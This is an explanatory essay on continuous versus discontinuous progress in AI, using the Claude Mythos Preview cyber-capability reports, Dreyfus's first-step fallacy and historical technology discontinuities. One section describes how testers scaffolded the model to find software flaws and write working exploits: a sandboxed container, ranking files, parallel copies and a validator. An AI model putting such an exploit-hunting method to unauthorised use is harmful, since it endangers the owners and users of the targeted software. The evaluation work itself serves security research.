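# Continuous versus discontinuous progress in AI capabilities

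## What the question asks and what each answer predicts

Researchers and forecasters have long disagreed about how the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) grow. Some think they build up gradually, so that past trends are a fair guide to what comes next, while others think they can jump suddenly. The disagreement matters most for general AI, which can do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. Much of the argument is about capability displays, which are publicly reported feats that people take as evidence of how far AI has come.

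One such display came on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them when a user told it to. Anthropic declined to release the model to the public and gave access only to selected partners, mostly for repairing important software.

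Some commentators thought Claude Mythos continued the usual pace of improvement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "incrementally better than previous recent models" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, and the computer scientist Cal Newport described "solid incremental progress" in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Anthropic had used the phrase "a step change" in a blog post that leaked two weeks before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the phrase in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The British government's AI Security Institute took a position between these two views. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a step up over earlier frontier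 models (the most capable models at a given date) in a field that was already moving fast.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) instead suspected that Anthropic had begun to train its models directly on cyberattacks, which would make the feat the result of a separate skill with its own cause. He called this speculation and claimed no inside information.

### Two questions in one word

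People use the word "continuous" when discussing two different questions. The first is whether a measure of some ability rises smoothly over time. The second is whether different abilities rise from one cause, so that gains in cyberattack and mathematics are signs of the same advance. Marcus and Anthropic's staff disagree about the size of a change, which concerns the first question. Beren accepts that the change was large and asks where it came from, which concerns the second. He could be right about the source whoever is right about the size.

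Answering one question doesn't answer the other, and there are past examples of all four combinations of answers. The chess and AlphaZero examples below come from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review of the arguments by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI.

| | Different abilities rise from one cause | Each ability rises from its own cause |
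|---|---|---|
| **The measure rises smoothly** | Larger training runs on general text, each of which lifts many skills by a modest amount | Chess programs before 2007, which improved fairly steadily and could do nothing but play chess |
| **The measure jumps** | AlphaZero, if its arrival was a jump: one learning method that mastered chess, shogi and Go | Chess programs in 2007, when ratings gained a bit over five years' worth of progress at once |

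The AlphaZero entry is tentative because AI Impacts had heard the claim of a jump but had not checked it. Even so, the table shows that a smooth curve does not prove a single general ability underlies it, and that a sudden gain in one skill does not prove the skill is independent of others. Even if Mythos Preview fell exactly on trend, we would still need to find out what the trend measures.

### The size of a jump

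AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes a measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose scores on a test have long risen by 10 points a year, and a new system then adds 50 points at once. At the old rate, those points would have taken 50 ÷ 10 = 5 years, so the discontinuity is five years in size. If the new system arrives six months after the previous best, the trend already accounts for 5 of the 50 points, and the discontinuity is four and a half years.

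Measuring jumps in years ahead of the trend allows comparison between chess ratings, ship tonnage and exam scores. AI Impacts concentrate on jumps of more than about ten years, which they describe as rare. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber tests and called that a big jump. Two people who say "discontinuity" may therefore mean jumps that differ in size by more than a factor of ten. Where the trend is steep, seven months of progress is still a large practical improvement.

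The size of a discontinuity, in years of progress, depends on the curve the analyst fits to past data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* gives a clear example in the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. If growth is assumed to be linear or exponential, tonnage shows eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years, and displacement shows six. If the same data are fitted with a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, neither measure shows a discontinuity above ten years.

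The choice of systems to compare matters as much as the choice of curve. The writer Ramez Naam compared Mythos Preview with earlier models on a common scale of general capability. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the model breaks the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but among all developers it only moves Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that this analysis is meaningful. Whether or not Naam's numbers are sound, a company that is catching up can jump while the frontier advances at its usual speed.

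A change of pace is different from a jump. If the invented score above starts rising by 20 points a year instead of 10, no single release produces a jump, but after five years the score is 50 points above the old trend, equal to five years of progress at the old rate. Someone looking only for jumps will miss this acceleration, though it may look like a jump to someone who sees only the final gap.

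The method doesn't work for measures that start from zero, because dividing any gain by a past rate of zero gives an infinite number of years. AI Impacts excluded such cases. This matters in cyber work because Carlini and colleagues put the previous Claude model's success rate at writing attacks unaided near 0%, so nearly any working successor would look discontinuous on that measure alone. Broader measures that already show some progress give a fairer comparison.

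### How developers make and test a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers feed the network huge quantities of text. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token (a chunk of text about as long as a word) that might come next, and a separate program then alters the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the unevenness of AI, gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gives a student a lower grade than he "deserved". Training should make that ending likely and "grapes" very unlikely. Developers don't have to list the skills they want the network to learn. It learns whatever helps it predict text, which includes a good deal of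 law, algebra and computer code.

According to Microsoft AI (2026), pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and competence but does not determine how it should behave or enable it to complete long tasks. Developers train for these afterwards, largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the grader is a person who picks the better of several answers. For a checkable task, a program can verify success without a person, for example by running tests on code. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. A developer can therefore train one skill much more than another at this stage, and outsiders may not see it. The description of training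 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety document for Mythos Preview, mentions "substantial post-training" but names none of the tasks involved.

RL strengthens attempts that sometimes succeed, so it can't improve a model on tasks where the model never succeeds. Beren thinks Mythos Preview overcame this limit in cyber work because it was already skilled in software engineering. If so, even a heavily targeted skill depends on broader abilities.

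A finished model only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a procedure. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple one. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program, use a debugger and test its guesses. Each file was first rated from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

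Testers also set a token budget, the amount of text that the model may read and write during a task. A larger budget allows a longer search. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Spending can therefore account for part of the capability a model appears to show. Epoch AI raises this doubt about the surge in software flaws that companies reported after April. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

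Most measurement uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which testers score models. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if some of its tasks were in the training text, because the model may answer them from memory. The Yale Review describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. A benchmark can also hide differences between models when it is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI found that several of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which made the two models look more alike than they were. Cyber testers have therefore turned to harder exercises, such as cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must find and complete a whole chain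 of attack.

### Three hypotheses about the cause

The broadest hypothesis is that one general ability underlies all the displays of skill, so models get better at hacking as they become more capable overall. Anthropic's account tends to support this. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model for its cyber abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They had direct knowledge of the model, which Beren lacked. But code and autonomy are only part of intellectual work, and the quoted statement would also be true if the improvements extended only to similar tasks.

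A narrower hypothesis is that some shared cause drives a cluster of abilities and leaves others largely alone. The leading candidate is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Cyberattack suits this training unusually well because, as Beren points out, judging whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and there is plenty of software to practise on. He attributes recent gains in olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering to the same method. If he is right, achievements in these fields are weak evidence about abilities that no program can grade.

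The remaining hypothesis is that each display has its own causes, namely the data, practice tasks and tools that a developer chose to build for it. One piece of evidence is that AI capabilities are jagged, meaning that models do well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. In humans, one skill often predicts similar skills, but The Yale Review denies that this holds for AI. Beren's explanation of Mythos Preview falls between this hypothesis and the previous one. He thinks a common method produced the model's capabilities, but that Anthropic had to aim it at cyber tasks specifically.

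Mixtures are possible and, on the face of it, likely. Pretraining could lift every skill a little while targeted RL adds tall spikes to a few, which is roughly how Beren pictures it. The practical issue is then how much of a given feat each cause explains. The hypotheses part company on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | One general ability | A shared cause for a cluster | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
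| **Correlations between tests** | High even between very different tests | High among mathematics, coding and cyber tests; lower between these and the rest | Low, once the general improvement of models over time is removed |
| **Timing across developers** | An ability appears when a developer's models reach a certain overall level, whether or not anyone aimed at it | Abilities in the cluster appear close together, as each developer expands the shared training | An ability appears when a developer works on it, on no common schedule |
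| **Transfer to untrained tasks** | Wide | Good within the cluster, weak outside it | Slight |
| **Small or specialised systems** | They trail large general models nearly everywhere | With the shared training, small models do well across the cluster | With work on one task, a small system can match the frontier on that task and fail elsewhere |

Correlations between skills need the most care to interpret, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Even two unrelated skills will be correlated in a sample that spans several years. A correlation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the models are of similar date or the analyst has removed the shared trend.

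The timing of similar advances at different companies is hard to interpret. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported "similar results" from his company's own coding model, according to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*. One would expect this if cyber skill follows from overall level, but also if both companies had trained on the same sort of task or had separately decided to work on cyberattack. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, offer a better test. Beren predicted in April 2026 that existing ones could reach similar cyber ability within about a year, given the right training. If they do so while their general scores remain well below those of Mythos Preview, that would seriously weaken the single-ability hypothesis. If they reach it only once their general scores have caught up, Beren's account would be much less convincing.

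Transfer is the most direct of the four because it measures whether training on one task improves performance on another. But measuring it requires knowing what a model was trained on, which developers of frontier models seldom publish. The cleaner results come from smaller experiments in which researchers choose the training tasks themselves.

Small models need to be compared with Mythos Preview on the same task. Epoch AI relay a claim by the security startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Marcus makes a similar point about open-weight models but concedes that they worked from "a simplified preparation". Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and turning it into a working attack is harder still. If a small model did all three with the same tools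 and token budget as Mythos Preview, that would be strong evidence against the view that these tasks require high general ability.

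## Whether a narrow success is a step toward general intelligence

Calling a narrow success a step toward general AI assumes that a path leads from one to the other. Critics have attacked this assumption, which they call the first-step fallacy, for more than half a century. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to argue against much of the AI research of his day. If the argument still applies, rising scores on cyber tests show that models are getting better at cyberattack but are not evidence that general AI is closer.

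### Dreyfus's argument

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of a 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) directed the charge at programs that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had presented in a 1968 volume. One solved algebra problems written in English, another solved analogy puzzles, and a program by Ross Quillian stored the meanings of 50 to 60 words as a network of links. Minsky estimated that Quillian's program held a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need a million. He admitted that all the programs worked best when given exactly the necessary facts and bogged down as their files grew. But he denied that their narrowness showed a lack of progress toward generality, because he saw them as steps toward ways of handling knowledge.

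Bar-Hillel had objected to this kind of reasoning in a talk to computer scientists. He said that people who get a machine to do something for the first time tend to believe that only technical work remains. In his view, getting a computer to do something a little is much easier than getting it to go from there to doing it well. Dreyfus thought this objection conceded too much, because it still treated the first success as a step toward the goal. He wrote that nobody can claim even an easy first step without a reason to believe that more steps of the same sort would eventually reach the goal, and that Minsky's programs might be "strides in the opposite direction".

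*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said that calling such programs progress was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey's altitude would rise smoothly as it climbed, bringing it nearer to the moon, but only until it reached the top of the tree.

In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows:

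1. An advance is a step toward general AI only if there is reason to think that further advances of the same kind would get there.
2. Success at a restricted task is not such a reason on its own, because the restriction may have removed whatever makes general intelligence hard.
3. Nobody has given any other reason in the case at hand.
4. Therefore nobody is entitled to call the advance a step toward general AI.

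The argument depends most on premise 3, since premise 1 mostly defines "step" and premise 2 is hard to deny. Premise 3 is a factual claim about a particular system at a particular date, so someone has to check it again for each new system. When Dreyfus checked it, he noted that none of the promised generalisations had appeared in five years, and he asked whether Quillian's store of data would grow in proportion to the number of entries or exponentially. Proportional growth would have been some reason to expect that extending the same methods could work. Minsky had conceded that he did not know how Quillian's methods would perform with a larger store of knowledge.

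The conclusion shows only that a claim of progress lacks support, and the claim could still be true. To show that a line of research leads nowhere, a critic must also show that its method cannot supply the missing ingredient, and Dreyfus's own record on such judgments is poor. He counted Arthur Samuel's checkers program among the dead ends, but later researchers regarded it as a forerunner of reinforcement learning. In 1992 he thought it likely that neural networks were merely getting their "deserved chance to fail", yet all of today's language models are neural networks. A defender could reply that he meant failure to reach general intelligence, which remains possible. Still, the claim that a result is not a step toward general intelligence is also a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as the opposite forecast does.

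Some of the researchers Dreyfus criticized replied to him. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968), an MIT memo, has a section on which parts of his case were empirical and which were a priori. John McCarthy, who named the field, was more conciliatory. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986), he accepted the history that Dreyfus and his brother told as roughly correct, but complained that it left out his own 1958 proposal to write programs with common sense. He wrote that this had looked hard from the beginning, so he had always expected AI to be a difficult scientific problem. At least one founder of the field, then, had never assumed that early successes would add up to general intelligence.

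### Mitchell's restatement and the role of common sense

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the charge in 2021. The first of four fallacies about AI that she identified is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop she opened, describes the fallacy as the belief that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress toward AI that works across all domains.

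Mitchell's examples are claims about famous systems. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, its quiz-playing system, as a first step into a new era of computing. Some called GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a step toward general intelligence. These quotations show that people keep making the claim, but not that it was wrong each time. Her argument that it was wrong relies on the obstacle Dreyfus named, which is common sense.

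Mitchell uses "common sense" to mean both a large stock of everyday facts and the ability to use them to recognise a situation, predict what will happen and decide what to do. She thinks it depends on the basic knowledge that infants have about space, time, causality, objects and other agents, and on the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. The neural networks of 2021 often took shortcuts instead, learning statistical associations in the training data that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. Dreyfus tells an often repeated and probably apocryphal story about such a shortcut. The American army trained a network to spot tanks among trees, and it worked well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and the ones without from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

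Dreyfus himself thought the difficulty was judging relevance. He imagines a baseball manager who consults a computer full of statistics and then sends in a substitute batter with a lower average than the man he replaces. The manager defends the choice by saying that the substitute does better in day games. The team's owner answers that he does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. Each new fact changes whether the substitution looks right, and adding facts to the computer doesn't settle which of them should count. Knowing which facts count requires already recognizing what sort of situation this is, which in turn requires knowing what matters in it. Dreyfus called this the circularity of relevance and thought that people escape it only through experience.

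Language models have become much better at everyday questions since 2021, so critics can no longer rely on obvious blunders as evidence. The dispute is now about how the models arrive at correct answers. In October 2025, Mitchell asked in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, whether reasoning models abstract as humans do, and called for assessments that go beyond simple accuracy. This is reasonable, since the tank detector was also accurate on its first photographs. But it makes the missing ingredient harder to observe, and a critic who keeps redefining that ingredient in ways that are harder to test will end up with a claim that no result could refute.

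### Whether breadth answers the charge

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Mitchell that GPT-3 does not belong in the same list as Deep Blue. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little data. But GPT-3 was capable of few-shot learning, while Deep Blue could not have learned checkers from sample games. A user could type a few worked examples of a new task, such as English words with their French equivalents, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its parameters.

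The reply has force because it bears on what "narrow" means. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as tied to a specific set of tasks and unable to generalise to contexts very different from those it has seen. When the context or the task changes even a little, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it. A model that picks up a task from a few typed examples does not need reprogramming for each change, so part of this description does not fit it. But few-shot learning alone doesn't establish that the model can generalise to very different contexts, because the training text may have contained many tasks like the new one.

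A blog post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, goes further than Ngo and defends even the game-playing systems. It argues that once researchers had solved one board game, they could apply the techniques to others that depend on searching through possible moves, which is how DeepMind got so quickly from its Go program, AlphaGo, to the more general MuZero. This is a fair point, though it describes progress within one family of tasks. The post then estimates that chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 perhaps 1%. Counted in factors of ten, GPT-3 is then closer to 100% than to chess, since it is two factors from the first and three from the second. But the figures come from what the author admits is a crude rule of thumb, and placing both systems on a single scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell denies. The post also grants that the first-step fallacy is real and that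 research tends to fit particular tasks too closely.

By 2026 the reply from breadth had become much stronger. A user can ask Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, then to translate a letter or check a proof. No system Dreyfus wrote about had this range. Breadth also gives defenders the kind of reason that is missing according to premise 3, because a single training method has kept extending to tasks that its developers did not build it for. I would not say this defeats the argument, but its third premise now needs support.

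A broad model's success may still be narrow if its breadth reflects how much the training data covers. If the data includes nearly everything people write about, a model could do thousands of tasks because each is familiar, yet fail at unfamiliar ones. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) separates generality, meaning good performance across a broad range of tasks, from intelligence, and criticises those who use intelligence-style benchmarks for assuming that these measure something stable. A model can be general in that sense without anyone knowing how it will perform on a task outside the range.

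The other is that a broad model may owe a particular feat to training for that kind of task. If Beren is right that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks, then the feat depended partly on that training, and the model's breadth would not make its cyber scores a measure of general progress. Dreyfus's argument requires evidence that the feat drew on abilities the model also uses elsewhere.

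Some evidence suggests that a narrow success can be a step toward general intelligence. Minsky's programs had to be given exactly the facts they needed, whereas Mythos Preview, in tests by Carlini and colleagues, had to find the relevant facts among a very large number of irrelevant ones. Within software, this looks much like the judgement of relevance that Dreyfus thought no store of facts could supply.

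Yet software is an unusually favourable place to exercise this judgement. The model can run a program, see whether it crashes and try again, so a wrong guess about what is relevant costs only a little money. The baseball manager has to choose once and can't find out afterwards what the other batter would have done, so success in software is weak evidence about how a model would handle decisions like his.

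### Current positions on language models and general AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed the most developed alternative among those who doubt that language models lead to general AI. He argues that text captures too little about the physical world and that predicting the next token is a poor way to plan. In his view, an intelligent machine needs a world model, a learned simulation that lets it predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them. He set out a design of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that would pursue it. His argument resembles Mitchell's about what infants know of objects and causes, but LeCun expects neural networks to learn such knowledge, mostly from video and other sensory data.

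His view is compatible with very large gains in cyberattack capabilities. Source code is text, and a computer reports the consequences of each action when the model takes it, so a system with no grasp of the physical world might still become an excellent hacker. Mythos Preview's success therefore does little to refute him, since it comes from a domain where his objections apply least.

Gary Marcus thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of data. He has long held that neural networks learn statistical regularities without forming reliable models of the things they describe, and that general AI will need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, Marcus offered the party game charades as a counterexample. Mitchell repeats it as an example of something that is easy for people but far harder than Go for AI,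 because it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

Newport's description of Mythos Preview as an incremental improvement concerns the size of the advance, not whether it is a step toward general intelligence. Someone convinced that language models are on the way to general AI could agree with it, because a steady path would produce small, regular improvements. He also compares the model's 83.1% on a cyber benchmark with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier Anthropic model, and adds that finding vulnerabilities was not a new capability. His warning that benchmarks are often narrow tests which researchers can tune their models to pass is more relevant to the first-step fallacy.

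In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the human effort needed to make a computer do a new task. Machine learning was one rung, because programmers could collect examples instead of writing out the logic, and pretrained language models were another. They accept that computing has become more general, but deny that anyone can tell from the current rung how many remain. They also argue that better methods don't quickly become useful applications, because organisations have to build products, find out where these fail and change how they work. On their view, Mythos Preview's cyber results could show a major advance in finding bugs without showing how soon AI will do most other jobs.

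Other researchers think that general learning methods, given enough computing power and experience, will supply whatever is missing. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that such methods have repeatedly beaten systems built around human knowledge of a task. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton propose that AI agents should now learn mainly from the results of their own actions, as human data runs short. Anthropic's statement that its model's cyber skills followed from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy fits this outlook. But these researchers disagree about language models. Sutton has called them a dead end, arguing that they learn to imitate what people write and do not learn from what happens when they act.

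Dreyfus took learning from trial and error seriously and thought it matched the way people acquire most skills. By 1992 a program had learned backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself and had reached the level of a good human tournament player. Dreyfus thought this approach still lacked a way to handle situations unlike those met in training, and a way for the machine to see each situation from some perspective and actively look for relevant information. He considered neither achievable with the knowledge of the time. Mythos Preview does look for relevant information in a body of code, so the general-learning camp can claim some progress there. Handling situations unlike those in training is still the main point of disagreement between the two sides.

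### What would count for or against the charge

Higher scores on the tests that models already take would do little to settle whether they are on a path to general AI, since scores could also rise under an approach that can never reach it. Failure on an easy task isn't decisive either. *Generative AI vs. AGI* points out that any real general intelligence, including that of humans, will learn some things much more efficiently than others.

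The amount of human work needed for each new ability would be more informative. If developers must build new practice tasks and automatic graders for every field they want a model to enter, and the effort does not fall from one field to the next, then success in cyberattack would be a step toward success in other fields only in the sense that the same company could repeat the process. This would support the charge. If the effort per field keeps falling, or models become good at tasks that no one trained them for and no program can grade, premise 3 fails and so does the charge. The fields compared must be quite unlike software, because even a narrow method may transfer to similar fields.

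Another test would be to change the environment. Dreyfus observed that the networks of his day could not recognise when what they had learned no longer applied, and that after an upheaval such as the oil crisis of 1973 even their human trainers might not know the right answers. An equivalent test for cyber work would use a computer system with an invented programming language, an unfamiliar design and no published information about its weaknesses. Testers could give the manual to a model and to skilled security researchers who had never seen the system. Both would probably do worse at first than on familiar software. If the model's performance collapsed while the researchers adapted, that would suggest its earlier success depended on knowledge of existing systems. If the model adapted about as well as the researchers without further training, the critics would have to explain what it still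 lacked.

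## Whether to expect a sudden jump: past technologies and theory

Nobody has built general AI yet, so people predict how it will arrive from the history of other technologies and from theories about what makes intelligence different. If large jumps are rare in technology, anyone who expects one in AI needs a good reason to treat AI as an exception.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts ran a long search for precedents. Its researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and the public, whom they paid for good suggestions. They then looked for historical data on measures that each candidate might have improved. For each data point, they judged from the earlier points whether progress had been linear or exponential, extended that trend to the new date, and converted any progress beyond the trend into years of progress at the old rate.

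A surplus can arise by chance when data are sparse. The series on European book production, for example, has one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the fitted curve. The researchers therefore also judged whether each advance was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and called those that were "robust".

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends (38 by the count in her summary). Ten events produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Five more produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and another 48 produced less certain jumps, because the earlier trends were too unclear to support a firm judgement.

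| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC** | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| **SS *Great Eastern*, 1858** | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| **First transatlantic telegraph, 1858** | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| **Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866** | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
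| **Paris Gun, 1918** | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| **First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919** | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| **George Washington Bridge, 1931** | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| **Nuclear weapons, 1945** | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| **First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957** | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
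| **The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987** | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most famous of these. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice its power, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more doublings, or some 5,600 years at that pace. AI Impacts calculates about 7,000 years. If growth is instead assumed to be linear, the old rate was only 1.5 times the power of TNT per thousand years, and the same rounded figures give about three million years. The jump is huge whether growth is assumed to be exponential or linear, but its size depends heavily on which is used.

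Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that may explain the jump in explosive power. Fission releases far more energy from a given mass than any chemical reaction does. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists realised that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, below which there is no explosion. However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

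The 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings had a different cause. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at about 106 knots, four times the speed of the fastest liner. The extra 80 knots or so would have taken 351 years at the old pace, which implies that ships had been gaining a little under a quarter of a knot a year. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they had lacked the range to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' aircraft of that year could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the record liner would average in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Because planes gained the range only later, sixteen years of improvements in their speed entered the record at once.

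Anyone tracking the speed and range of planes separately could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a ballistic missile must travel very fast to cross the ocean. A jump on one measure can therefore come from steady progress on others. Something similar could happen in AI with any task that needs several skills at once. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. If companies replaced human drivers only at that point, bicycle safety would jump.

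Jumps were more common in features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, than in other measures, which averaged 0.7. Ship size jumped because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a giant ship was a good idea, although the ship never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The general capability of AI is closer to what the whole industry is trying to improve, so this pattern suggests it will jump less often than a single skill that one company might decide to pursue.

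Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump may signal further fast progress rather than a one-off gain.

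Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess ratings jumped by about five years of progress in 2007. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had just two years of earlier data. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, and both covered narrow tasks.

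### How common such jumps are

About 32% of the trends contained at least one robust jump of over a century. AI Impacts describes this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will have such a jump, because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Averaged over all the years they examined, these jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend. That average includes long stretches of ancient history, when technology advanced slowly and records were poor.

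The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had no obvious reason to favour sudden ones. After reading about each, usually in its Wikipedia entry, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He then assumed that closer study would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, and rounded this up to about 10%.

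Sempere also estimated how long a technology takes to have its first big jump. Excluding printing, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that has such a jump at some point, or 0.1% a year for one picked at random.

Sempere's list is fairer than AI Impacts's, but his judgements are less exact. He counted aviation as a big jump because the Wright brothers made rapid and unusual progress on powered flight, while Grace's figures show that their aircraft was barely faster than ships. Both can be right, since Sempere was judging a new ability and Grace was measuring speed. Sempere also suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would find too many of them.

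A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied eight of the technologies on Sempere's list. Sempere thought seven of those eight had plausibly had big jumps, and the group had confirmed large jumps in three of the seven. If the same share of his twelve plausible cases held up, about five of the fifty technologies would have had large jumps, close to his 10%. The researcher added that some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Eight cases are too few to estimate how much lower.

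For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to 30%, with a chance of about 2% a year if such a jump comes at all. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment, and suggested as one possible reason that GPT-3 may have been a discontinuity. Commenters disagreed, arguing that any jump came from OpenAI's decision to spend more and that the technology itself had stayed on trend. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest language model before it, but its error in predicting text was roughly in line with the trend across earlier models of different sizes.

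When a trend is already steep, even an enormous jump in spending can look small. One commenter in the same discussion imagined a secret project costing $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. This is a ten-thousandfold increase, but the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing so fast that the project would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend. It would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts's standard, although a government that learned of it would still worry.

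Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight almost anything is continuous on some graph. The spread of coronavirus followed a smooth curve and still surprised governments. He proposed asking whether a change is sudden for the people who have to respond to it, as large European ships were for the Aztecs. This question is better for someone planning a response, but the answer depends partly on how closely people were watching, so it cannot replace measuring trends.

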